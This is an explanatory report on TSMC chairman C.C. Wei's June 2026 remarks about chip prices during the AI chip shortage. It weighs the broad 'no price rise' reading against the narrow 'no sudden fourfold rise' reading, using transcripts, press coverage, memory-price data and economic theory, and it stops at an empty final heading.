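# TSMC's June 2026 pledge on chip prices during the AI shortage

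## How TSMC sells chips, and why they were scarce in 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips, and it makes the Nvidia processors that much of the AI industry relies on. On 4 June 2026, the day of its annual shareholders' meeting, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei answered a question about whether the company could raise prices while demand for AI chips far exceeded supply. Some outlets reported his answer as a promise of stable prices. Others reported that he would like to charge more but would not do it abruptly, as memory-chip makers had. Seven weeks later, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) relayed a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that TSMC planned to raise prices the following year. The significance of Wei's answer depends a good deal on how TSMC prices its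 work and how long the shortage is likely to last.

### Wafers, nodes and packaging

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. According to its annual report for 2025, it has never designed or sold a chip under its own name, so it does not compete with its customers. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) cites TrendForce's estimate that TSMC had 69.9% of the market that year, on sales of $122.54 billion. Samsung came second with $12.63 billion. TSMC puts its own share at 40%, using a wider definition of the market that includes packaging, testing and the output of companies that manufacture their own chips. For someone who needs an AI chip made, the 70% figure is more accurate but probably still too low, since TSMC's lead is widest in the newest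 technology.

TSMC sells by the wafer, a disc of silicon (12 inches across in modern factories, or "fabs") on which a foundry makes many chips at once before cutting them apart. A customer's cost per chip therefore depends on the price of the wafer, the size of the chip and how many of the chips work.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer node, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. A new node lets designers fit more circuitry into the same area and run it faster or on less power. TSMC expects A14, the node due in 2028, to run 10% to 15% faster than its 2nm node at the same power, or to use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% more circuitry in a given area. The company calls 7nm and newer nodes "advanced", and they brought in 69% of its wafer revenue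 in 2024 and 74% in 2025. Older nodes, such as 12nm, 16nm and 28nm, are called mature.

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, need the advanced nodes because electricity and heat limit how much computing a data centre can hold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4nm process, an improved version of 5nm, and their successor, Rubin, uses 3nm.

Besides a good node, a large accelerator needs advanced packaging, which joins several chips and stacks of memory into one module. Lithography machines can print only a limited area in one exposure (the "reticle" size), so an accelerator bigger than that has to consist of several chips side by side. It also needs very fast access to memory, which comes as separate stacks of chips. CoWoS, TSMC's main version of this packaging, combines several processor chips with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and demand for it has surged with AI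 since 2023, according to TSMC's annual report. By October 2026 TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle size and developing one fourteen times the reticle size.

Packaging has its own production lines and capacity limit, so a customer can have finished wafers and still be unable to ship accelerators. In July Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript. He welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel, saying it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers. It is easier for TSMC to welcome a rival in packaging because packaging is a small part of its business, just over 10% of revenue in 2025 according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the January call.

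### Who buys, and how they agree a price

TSMC's customers include Nvidia, Apple, Google, Amazon, Qualcomm, Arm, MediaTek and Intel, which is also a competitor. Companies headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of its revenue in 2025.

The largest customer is almost certainly Nvidia. TSMC's accounts refer only to "client A" and "client B", according to a Taiwan News story that user nl (2026) copied to the SemiWiki forum. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said his company was now TSMC's biggest customer. Client A spent NT$726.9 billion ($23.2 billion) in 2025, and its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 12% to 19% in a year. Apple, long the largest customer, accounted for about 17%, according to figures from the analyst Sravan Kundojjala that AI Gossip (2026) reposted.

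TrendForce cites analyst estimates, first reported by CNBC, that Nvidia would account for about $33 billion, or 22%, of TSMC's 2026 revenue. Those figures imply total revenue of $150 billion, but TSMC's October forecast implies about $176 billion, so at least one of the Nvidia figures is out of date. With the higher total, $33 billion would be 19% of revenue and 22% would be nearly $39 billion, so Nvidia's share is roughly a fifth either way.

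TSMC publishes no price list. It negotiates with each customer separately and in confidence, usually months before the new price applies. For example, Wei reportedly visited Apple's headquarters in August 2025 and told executives that Apple faced its largest price rise in years and would no longer have guaranteed access to capacity. iPhone in Canada's *Is Nvidia Replacing Apple as TSMC’s Most Important Customer?* (2026) relayed the story five months later. The talks over 2027 prices followed a similar calendar and were reported in July 2026. Outsiders have to rely on leaks and analysts' estimates to learn what a wafer costs, and to check any promise about prices.

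The same wafer may also have more than one price. Under the arrangement Nikkei described for 2027, a customer commits to a volume in advance at a base price, and pays a surcharge on any high-performance chips it orders beyond that volume. A customer that commits to 10,000 wafers of these chips and later needs 12,000 would pay the base price on all of them and the surcharge on the last 2,000. During a boom, when most customers have underestimated their needs, the surcharge could matter as much as the base price.

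Newer nodes cost more per wafer, so a company that moves its next chip from 3nm to 2nm pays more even if TSMC keeps both prices the same.

Customers can't switch suppliers quickly because a chip design is specific to one foundry's process. TSMC said in a call that SemiWiki reproduced that customers now start working with it at least two to three years ahead. A customer who dislikes next year's price can therefore do little about it in time.

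TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, shows how well it does from the prices it charges. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026, which means $67.70 of every $100 in sales remained to cover research, overheads, tax and profit. The direct cost includes the gradual write-off of factory equipment, so an old node tends to be very profitable once TSMC has written its machines off, while a new one lowers the company's average margin at first.

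### The shortage in figures

TSMC reports its revenue by type of product and counts AI accelerators under high-performance computing (HPC). At every results call in 2026, it reported growth in HPC and raised its forecast for company growth.

| Results call | Revenue, quarter just ended | HPC share of revenue | Forecast 2026 revenue growth (in US dollars) | 2026 capital spending budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
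| 16 April | $35.9 billion | 61% | above 30% | towards the high end of $52–56 billion |
| 16 July | $40.2 billion | 66% | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| 15 October | $46.7 billion | 68% | about 44% | $60–64 billion |

The April row comes from LSEG's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the July row comes from LSEG's transcript of the next call. The October row comes from 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) confirms the forecast and the budget.

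The 44% figure looks sound. The first three quarters add up to $122.8 billion, slightly more than all of 2025. Adding $53.3 billion, the midpoint of TSMC's fourth-quarter guidance, gives $176.1 billion, 44% above the 2025 total.

The HPC share includes more than AI chips. The category also covers PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations, and Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* points out that it includes Apple's Mac processors. Still, AI is the most likely reason for the rise. TSMC had expected PC shipments to fall in 2026, and when an analyst asked in July what was behind the higher spending and sales forecasts, Wei said it was all related to AI.

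These figures don't measure the shortage, because when a company sells all the leading-edge wafers it can make, its revenue reflects what it produced and excludes the orders it couldn't fill. Much of the improvement between April and October probably came from greater supply. TSMC was getting more wafers out of existing fabs, converting 5nm machines to make 3nm wafers and sharing capacity between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. It was also starting to sell 2nm wafers in quantity (8% of wafer revenue by the third quarter).

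There is no official figure for the unmet demand. In July, Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders told Wei that investors assumed demand for 3nm and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the real figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number and said only that the gap was very big.

The shortage did not affect all of TSMC's chips. Wei said in July that among chips made on mature nodes, only those with some connection to AI were scarce, mainly the ones that manage power in data centres, along with sensors. Demand for consumer products was weak, partly because expensive memory had pushed up the cost of phones and PCs.

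At a news conference after the June shareholders' meeting, Wei said that the machines for making advanced chips were also in short supply and that "restrictions are everywhere" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, Taipei Times). Six weeks later the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts that he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans. The two statements can both be true if TSMC had reserved its machines early enough, as Huang said it does.

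TSMC responded by spending more. Its capital budget, the money for factories and machines, started the year at $52 billion to $56 billion and rose in July to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It spent $101 billion over the previous three years combined. About 70% to 80% of the 2026 budget goes to advanced nodes and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing and related work. Wei attributed the July increase first to demand and second to rising machine prices, so not all of it buys extra capacity. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach even the bottom of the range it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter, well above what it spent in any of the first three.

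Very little of this money could help in 2026. Wei told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full output, which makes three to five years in all. (In July he spoke of more than five years, but that count starts with the development of the technology and the product.) The additions that will arrive sooner are ones TSMC had already started:

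- A new 3nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should begin volume production in the first half of 2027.
- The second fab in Arizona, also 3nm, should follow in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of the earlier plan.
- Another 3nm fab in Tainan, which TSMC announced in October, has a date in the first half of 2028, and a fab in Japan should start at some point that year.

TSMC also expects its annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027. Output takes time to build up after production starts, so most of the new 3nm supply will reach customers in 2028 or later.

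Demand may well keep pace. In July, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked Wei whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027, even with the larger budget. Wei replied that he believed demand would be very strong "all the way to probably 2029, 2030", but that he was not sure whether it would dip along the way.

Wei has an interest in sounding confident, but he also has reason to be careful, because TSMC will be left with empty fabs if he is wrong. He said on the same call that he does not just add up what customers say they need, since they are all aggressive and the total is too high. TSMC checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage, and by October it was sending its own teams to look at construction and power supply at American sites.

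Strong demand until 2030 would not necessarily mean a shortage until 2030, and Wei did not quite answer the question about the end of 2027. His firmest statement on that point came in April, when he said he expected supply to stay very tight while the new fabs were being built. Buyers can therefore reasonably plan for scarcity through 2027. From 2028, they can only guess whether AI demand will grow faster than the new fabs can meet it.

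## Establishing what C.C. Wei promised on 4 June 2026

Wei talked about prices twice that day, first to shareholders at the meeting in Hsinchu and then to reporters afterwards. Many outlets combined the two sets of remarks, but he described the limit on price rises differently each time. The promise of stable prices that some outlets reported matches neither version.

### What he told shareholders

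Wei was asked whether TSMC could raise prices for its customers. Shareholders would gain from an increase, so he was explaining to them why TSMC didn't charge more, rather than reassuring buyers. The longest English quotation of his answer is in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper that carried an early version of the Reuters story. "I'd like to do that ... we still need to make money," Wei replied. He then said TSMC didn't want to "suddenly raise prices like memory companies do" because that was not sustainable, and added, "We're not that kind of company."

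The Taiwanese magazine Money Weekly (2026), in *魏哲家大談記憶體 提及突然拉漲不能長久*, printed what looks like Wei's actual Chinese, including filler words. He said that customers are partners, but "we still have to make money" (賺錢還是要賺錢). Even so, he said, TSMC should not suddenly do what the memory companies had done, using the word "suddenly" (突然) twice in the same sentence. He described what those companies had done only by saying they "went like this" (就這樣子了) and shooting his hand upwards. He then said "that can't last" (這樣不可長久啦) and added that he wasn't criticising anyone, which got a laugh.

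So the limit he gave shareholders, as far as anyone quoted it, consisted of an adverb and a gesture.

The Money Weekly quotation doesn't include "I'd like to do that" and probably starts just after it. A 10 June article in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報), *台積電釋出新訊號 ! BBC曝 : 魏哲家想漲價、財務長1句話「點關鍵」* (2026), has a Chinese equivalent. It quotes Wei as telling the meeting 當然會想漲價, "of course [we] would want to raise prices". The article summarised a BBC report, so the Chinese may be a translation back from English and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Wei's remarks to reporters provide better support.

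### What he told reporters afterwards

In *魏哲家：羨慕記憶體廠毛利率80％太甜了 台積電不會突然漲價*, also in the Liberty Times, 洪 (2026) reports that Wei told journalists TSMC aimed to be a reliable supplier and that trust between it and its customers meant 不會突然漲價四倍, "not suddenly raising prices fourfold". He called the memory makers' 80% gross margins "too sweet" and unrealistic, but also said TSMC would treat 80% as a target, which makes it unlikely that he had just promised to leave prices alone.

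Reuters's fuller version, which The Standard in Hong Kong published, separates the two occasions. In the meeting, Wei said he would "like to do that", meaning raise prices. Afterwards he told reporters, "I envy their 80% gross margins, but I would never do that," meaning raise prices the way memory firms had. The two remarks are therefore consistent.

Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* reports the same remark as a refusal to impose "all of a sudden 400% hikes in the short term". A 400% rise leaves a price at five times its old level, while "fourfold" suggests four times. The Chinese phrase can mean either. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because Wei was plainly using the number to mean "an enormous amount" rather than to set an exact limit.

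In *TSMC's Wei* (2026), Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) quotes Wei as telling reporters that TSMC "wants to raise prices and is working on it". The agency's round-up of the three-hour meeting, *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Addresses US Fab Progress, Competition, and More* (Zhang, 2026), contains the same statement. Both English texts are machine translations from the same website, and they are not very careful, since the site's summary of Zhang's article misdates the meeting to 2025.

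The translation is accurate where it can be compared with the Chinese. The agency's original report opens with Wei's envy of the 80% margins and his assurance that TSMC is a reliable company that 不會像記憶體廠突然漲價4倍, "won't suddenly raise prices fourfold like the memory makers". The English opening matches it clause for clause.

"Working on it" is still weak evidence that Wei announced a price rise. In both CNA reports, the next sentence is about TSMC's gross margin, which had climbed from over 40% to over 60% thanks to its employees' efforts. He may have meant a general effort to earn more from each wafer rather than a particular round of increases. The CNA reports do add a second newsroom's account of him saying that he wanted to charge more. They also report him saying that wafer prices should recover the value TSMC is due, a phrase he and his finance chief both used again later.

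### How one answer produced opposite headlines

Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*, wrote in Tom's Hardware that Wei would "keep prices stable, refrain from implementing price hikes". The trade site All About Industries also wrote that TSMC intended to keep prices stable, and LatestLY, in the full headline of *TSMC CEO C C Wei Rejects RAM Pricing Tactics Amid AI Boom*, credited him with a commitment to "stable costs". Miami Herald's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* opens a little more carefully, stating that TSMC could be squeezing its customers but that Wei "said he won't".

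Other outlets reported the opposite. At 13:44 on the day of the meeting, the Chinese financial site 金融界 published *台积电CEO押注AI增长 暗示可能提高芯片价格* (2026), whose title means that TSMC's chief was betting on AI growth and hinting at higher chip prices. The headline of The Manila Times' *TSMC boss bets big on AI growth* (2026) added that he would "like" to raise chip prices. The strongest claim came from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), whose headline said Wei had hinted at an imminent price rise.

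All of these can come from the same few sentences. Wei said he would like to charge more, but not suddenly and not like the memory makers. Depending on which part an editor puts first, the headline becomes "TSMC boss would like to raise prices" or "TSMC won't raise prices like memory makers". The second is accurate, but it becomes "TSMC won't raise prices" as soon as someone shortens it.

DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026) summed up Wei's assurance as 不亂漲價, a promise not to raise prices recklessly or arbitrarily. Without the character 亂, which means "recklessly" or "arbitrarily", the phrase would be 不漲價, a promise not to raise prices at all.

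The word "stable" may have moved from partnerships to prices in the same way. TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, reported Wei as saying that TSMC had to make money but that stable partnerships were the foundation of its long-term business. Money Weekly also used the word to describe the relationship with customers. Wei does not call prices stable or promise to keep them stable in any of the direct quotations above. It is impossible to tell whether Morales or an editor made that change, but more accurate versions were available. DIGITIMES's *魏哲家3金句* (2026) had "won't suddenly raise prices like memory" in its headline at 12:08 Taiwan time, about twelve hours before the Tom's Hardware story appeared.

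The 快科技 headline exaggerates in the other direction by presenting a price rise as imminent. Wei gave no timing in any of the quotations, and the article based that claim on supply-chain reports about TSMC's plans.

English readers who preferred a Taiwanese source had little to correct either impression. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026), CNA's English account of the meeting, covers dividends, Intel, Elon Musk and the birth rate of TSMC's employees, but not prices.

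### What each reading would rule out

On the broad reading, Wei promised that TSMC would not raise its prices. On the narrow reading, he promised only that it would not raise them suddenly or several-fold, as memory makers had. The narrow reading contains two separate limits, one on speed and one on size, and they rule out different things. Some hypothetical price rises make the difference clearer:

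| Price rise | Broad reading: no rise | Narrow reading: limit on speed | Narrow reading: limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% next year, agreed months ahead | Breaks it | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10% at once, without notice | Breaks it | Breaks it | Allowed |
| 50% next year, agreed months ahead | Breaks it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fourfold, in steps over several years | Breaks it | Allowed | Breaks it |
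| Fourfold at once | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The first row is the ordinary case at TSMC, and only the broad reading would protect a customer from it.

The 50% increase in the third row should worry a buyer. It would severely strain most chip budgets, yet it is smaller than any increase Wei described. It might break the spirit of his remarks about partnership, but a customer would struggle to find a sentence that forbids it.

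An even narrower reading is that Wei ruled out only a rise that is both sudden and several-fold, as in the last row. This is the literal meaning of what he told reporters. He went slightly further with shareholders, objecting to a sudden rise without giving a number, although his hand gesture suggests he had a steep rise in mind.

No account reports that Wei named a percentage TSMC would stay below or specified which process nodes he meant. The accounts also don't report whether the assurance covered advanced packaging, or whether it applied to surcharges on extra orders as well as to base prices. None gives an end date either. The closest thing to one is 洪's report that Wei hoped TSMC's chairman would be able to say the same thing in 10, 20 or 30 years.

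Wei also didn't tie the assurance to any contract, and the shareholders didn't vote on it. TSMC (2026) lists two major resolutions from the meeting, in which the shareholders acknowledged the business report and accounts for 2025 and approved changes to the articles of incorporation. This report uses "pledge" for convenience to describe Wei's answer to a question from the floor and his later remarks to the press.

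### The July restatement

Wei returned to the subject on TSMC's second-quarter results call on 16 July, and his answer there is the best evidence of what he meant in June. He spoke in English, so readers don't have to rely on a translation, and TSMC posts the transcript on its website. The company added a passage on its finances to the transcript after the call, so it could also have corrected the pricing answer if he had misspoken.

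The JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan had asked about profitability, and his question came close to inviting TSMC to announce price increases. He argued that a leading-edge foundry has few competitors and should earn better margins than a memory maker in the long run. He also suggested that TSMC was under less pressure over its prices now that it was no longer the most profitable chip manufacturer.

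Wei restated the question as one about wafer pricing strategy and the right gross margin, and answered, "The higher, the better, of course." According to LSEG's transcript, he then qualified this by saying that TSMC is a partner, that its customers have to succeed, and that he doesn't want to squeeze them out of the market. He said TSMC does not "suddenly increase our price" by "4x or 5x", because customers could not survive that. Instead, he said, "we earn our value", and TSMC makes sure that its gross margin is enough to pay for long-term expansion.

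Wei finished by joking that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% margin. He then swapped the digits and said he would be happy with 68%, close to the 67.7% TSMC had just reported.

Wei did not promise to hold prices in this answer. He committed to earning enough margin to fund expansion, which a company spending more on factories could, if anything, use to justify an increase. His reason for the limit also helps clarify whether it applies to the speed or the size of price increases. If his concern is that customers can't survive a fourfold price, spreading the rise over several years would not help them much, so the limit seems to apply to size, however gradual the rise. He again gave no number below "4x".

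One objection is that six weeks had passed and Wei had a motive to redefine his promise. On 24 June, TechNews had reported that TSMC was telling customers to expect increases of 5% to 10% on 7nm and all newer nodes. By July, a promise merely to avoid fourfold rises would have been much easier to defend than a promise to freeze prices.

But the July answer is hardly a redefinition, because Wei had said nearly all of it on 4 June: the partnership with customers, the word "suddenly", the fourfold rise, the envy of memory margins and the value that TSMC is due. The chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, had taken the same line before the TechNews report. In a BBC interview within a week of the shareholders' meeting, summarised in The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises*, he said "We reflect our value" and left open the possibility of increases.

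The Chinese business site TMTPost (2026) stretched Wei's July answer in the headline of a sympathetic report, writing that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices sharply because of tight supply. "Suddenly" and "sharply" fairly reflect what he said, but TMTPost added the part about tight supply. Wei never said that scarcity would play no role in what TSMC charges.

The record strongly supports the narrow reading. The broad reading depends on headlines and paraphrases, and it requires Wei to have promised a price freeze in the same answer in which he said he would like to raise prices. A customer who took him at his word on 4 June had reason to rule out a repeat of what had happened to memory prices, but no reason to budget for 2027 without a price increase.

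## Testing the reasons TSMC gave for holding back

No contract held TSMC to Wei's assurance, so customers could rely on it only as far as TSMC had its own reasons to keep it. Wei said that TSMC needs its customers' trust, that it needs those customers to stay in business, and that its margin only has to cover expansion. The first reason holds up fairly well. The second applies to some phone-chip designers but hardly to Nvidia, and the third sets no limit on prices.

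### Wei's three reasons

Wei told reporters in June that TSMC would not copy the memory makers because trust between a supplier and its customers takes a long time to build, according to Central News Agency. He expanded on this in July, when an analyst asked about competition from Samsung and Intel. Repeating a customer's line, he said that choosing a foundry's technology is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", according to LSEG's transcript. The customer has to spend about five years learning the process, making test chips and preparing capacity with the foundry.

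A customer that has done all this can't leave quickly, and TSMC could take advantage of that. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once one side has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere, the other side can demand better terms. Customers know this before they commit, so a foundry with a record of exploiting them would find it harder to win their next design. This is a good reason for restraint, but almost everyone who needed a leading-edge AI chip in 2026 was already a TSMC customer, and a bad reputation would have taken years to affect its sales.

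The reason about margins is easier to check, and TSMC's margin was already more than enough to pay for that year's expansion. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took in NT$783 billion in cash from its operations and spent NT$496 billion on factories and equipment. After NT$156 billion in dividends, it had about NT$131 billion left, and it ended the quarter with $110 billion in cash and securities.

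Spending will probably rise in 2027. 张 cites an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for that year and a UBS forecast of $90 billion. At its second-quarter rate, TSMC's operating cash flow would be about $99 billion a year. That would cover even the UBS figure, but it would cover dividends too only if sales kept growing, which they did, by 16%, in the following quarter. So if TSMC charged only what it needed for expansion, it would have little reason to raise prices in 2027. But Wei only ever described the margin TSMC needs as a minimum.

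TSMC's remaining claim was that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price rise. Memory prices had just risen enough to provide a rough test of that claim.

### What the memory makers did

DRAM is the standard working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The research firm TrendForce tracks the contract prices that large buyers pay for conventional DRAM, which excludes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside AI accelerators. The first row below is TrendForce's figure for the end of 2025, as reported by Evertiq (2026). The next two rows come from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), and the last from its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The right-hand column multiplies the rises together.

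| Quarter | Rise in contract price | Price compared with the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 1.5 times |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | 2.8–3.0 times |
| Q2 2026 (forecast) | 58–63% | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Q3 2026 (forecast) | 13–18% | 5.0–5.7 times |

The second-quarter forecast was probably about right. According to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), memory shipments grew only modestly that quarter, so most of the extra revenue must have come from higher prices.

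Wei's "fourfold" was therefore a fair description. The table also gives some idea of what he meant by "suddenly", which he never defined. The DRAM price increase he objected to took about nine months, in three quarterly steps.

The effect on profits was large. Micron (2026), the largest American memory maker, reported a gross margin of 83% in its cloud memory business for the quarter to May, up from 58% a year earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that Micron's total revenue more than quadrupled to $41.46 billion and that the company forecast a gross margin of about 86% for the next quarter. Three weeks later, Wei said he was jealous of an 86% margin, very likely Micron's. TechNews noted in June that Samsung and SK hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, had each made more profit than TSMC in a single quarter.

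Phone and PC makers were struggling. TrendForce expected memory prices to rise more slowly in the third quarter because these buyers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. If wafer prices had also risen fourfold, some companies that design chips for cheap phones might well have gone out of business, or at least stopped using the newer nodes.

AI buyers coped with higher memory prices. TrendForce reported that cloud companies accepted the increases in the first quarter and other buyers followed. Micron's cloud memory revenue was four times as high as a year before. If Nvidia could pay several times the old price for memory, it is unlikely that it would collapse if TSMC charged it, say, 50% more. Wei's concern for his customers' survival is a reason to limit price increases on phone chips. By itself, it would justify charging AI customers more than everyone else, rather than holding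 back on prices for all customers.

Wei also said that prices like the memory makers' could not last. He told reporters that buyers would find ways round the shortage, such as putting less memory into each device, and that the shortage would not be painful for three years in a row. Price rises slowed in July, which fits his prediction, but prices were still going up and were already more than four times their old level.

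Some memory makers had also begun to offer price stability. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that restrict further increases. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), the suppliers wanted steady cash to pay for new factories and research, which is close to Wei's argument. However, they promised stability only after raising their prices, and their biggest customers signed anyway. This counts against the idea that a sudden price rise destroys a supplier's relationships.

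### Why memory prices move faster than wafer prices

Memory makers have less goodwill to lose, because standard memory is interchangeable. A server that takes Samsung's DRAM will usually take Micron's too. HBM is less interchangeable, since each accelerator maker has to test and approve a supplier's version. When memory is plentiful, buyers go wherever it is cheapest, so a maker that held back on prices during a shortage could expect little loyalty. High prices in a shortage also help cover losses from gluts like the one in 2023, when Micron's gross margin for the financial year was negative.

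How buyers and sellers agree on prices also matters. Large buyers renegotiate memory contracts every quarter or even every month, and others buy on a spot market, where prices can change daily. On 2 February, a month into the first quarter, TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in DRAM contract prices from 55–60% to 90–95%. An annual memory budget completed in late December would have been badly wrong by mid-February.

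A TSMC wafer carries one customer's design and is useless to anyone else, so finished wafers have no spot market or daily price.

Nobody can buy cheap TSMC wafers and resell them at the market price, either. If a memory maker underpriced its chips, traders would soon be reselling them at a profit. TSMC's cheap wafers instead benefit chip designers such as Nvidia, which are free to charge whatever they can get for the finished product.

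This explains why foundry prices move slowly, but not why they should stay low, because a foundry can easily overcharge a customer who can't leave for five years.

### Why a seller might charge less than it could

TSMC had too many customers throughout 2026, but it didn't raise its price enough to bring demand down to supply, as the textbook account says a seller would. Economists have puzzled over similar behaviour for decades.

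Arthur Okun, in *Prices and Quantities* (1981), distinguished auction markets, where prices move continuously to balance supply and demand, from customer markets, where buyers return to a seller they already know. Finding a new supplier takes time and money, so a regular customer will put up with a price slightly above the best one available. But a customer who feels exploited starts looking elsewhere and may not come back. Okun argued that sellers therefore offer an unwritten deal he called the "invisible handshake". They raise prices when their costs go up, which customers accept as fair, and avoid raising them just because demand is strong.

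This is close to what Wei described, and TSMC's customers face far higher switching costs than Okun's shoppers. Those costs make a reputation for fairness matter more to new customers, but they also let TSMC raise prices further before an existing customer leaves.

Dennis Carlton put more weight on the practical difficulty of finding the right price. He argued in *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991) that price is only one way of deciding who gets scarce goods, and not always the most efficient. A seller who knows its customers well can ration supply itself and may do it better than an auction would. TSMC has this sort of knowledge. Its checks on data centres help it avoid sending wafers to a company that would leave the chips in a warehouse, whereas an auction would send them to the highest bidder regardless. Wei said in July that TSMC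 was working with customers to allocate wafers among the different kinds of processor that AI data centres need.

Carlton also had evidence on prices. *The Rigidity of Prices* (1986) used records of what American companies paid their suppliers between 1957 and 1966. Some buyers had paid the same price for years. The longer a buyer and seller had dealt with each other, the smaller their price changes tended to be, and there was a weak tendency for those changes to be more frequent. Long relationships therefore tended to bring small adjustments rather than a frozen price, which is good support for the narrow reading of Wei's pledge but rather weakens the case for the broad one.

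Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested ideas about fairness in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986) by telephoning randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver. They described a company's decision and asked whether it was acceptable or unfair. Different groups, usually of about 100 people each, heard different versions, so the researchers could see which details affected their answers.

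In the best-known question, a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, which 82% of respondents called unfair. In another, a grocer pays 30 cents more per lettuce because of a shortage and passes the 30 cents on to customers. Only 21% objected. In both cases goods were scarce and the customer paid more, but only the grocer's costs had gone up.

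Whether people thought a price rise was fair also depended on its form. When a car dealer with a two-month waiting list began charging $200 above the list price, 71% thought it unfair. When a dealer with the same waiting list stopped giving a $200 discount, which raised the price by the same amount, only 42% did. People seemed to treat the list price as something they were entitled to and the discount as a favour.

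These were members of the public judging shops, and the sums were small. Nvidia's purchasing managers are presumably less sentimental about prices, but some evidence suggests that companies think in a similar way. In interviews for *Asking About Prices* (1998), Alan Blinder and colleagues asked executives at 200 American companies which of twelve theories explained why they didn't change prices more often. Okun's unwritten deal came fourth.

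TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, talked as if customers cared about the justification for higher prices. In June he told the BBC that inflation had increased TSMC's costs, according to the text of the interview carried by MyJoyOnline. PC Gamer's *The BBC quizzed chip maker TSMC on the possibility of increased prices* adds that he counted factories in several countries as part of the "value" he wanted TSMC's prices to reflect. In October Wei said prices would vary with the technology and the location of the factory, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). Inflation and foreign factories are both costs. Neither man gave the shortage as a reason to charge more in these remarks, although it was the most obvious one.

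### Keeping customers away from rivals

TSMC may also have held back because high prices would encourage its customers to pay for a competitor. Joe Bain argued in 1949 that a dominant company may set its price below the most profitable level to make its market less attractive to newcomers. TSMC's customers are rich enough to create a competitor by promising orders to Intel or Samsung or by building a factory.

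Wei has never given this as a reason for restraint, so it is an inference. He has come close, saying in July that TSMC considers the competition "every time when we think about business", although he was answering a question about capacity, and in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. Price rises can also help rivals directly. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes an industry discussion about whether Intel could now adjust its own prices more freely. If Intel could charge more without losing orders, it could pay for its factories more easily.

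But low prices are a weak defence during a shortage. A customer who can't get wafers at all has a much stronger motive to fund a rival than one who pays 10% more for them. The JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan similarly suggested in July that a market leader should not want supply to fall short for long. Plans for Elon Musk's chip factory, Terafab, went ahead despite TSMC's restraint. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the factory.

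If moving to another foundry takes five years, a customer considering Intel in 2026 should care about what TSMC will charge in 2031. A low price today will discourage that customer from switching only if the customer expects TSMC to keep prices low, so the argument about rivals also depends on trust.

Fear of rivals doesn't seem to have made TSMC timid. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought the main message of the October results call was that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

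### The case for scepticism

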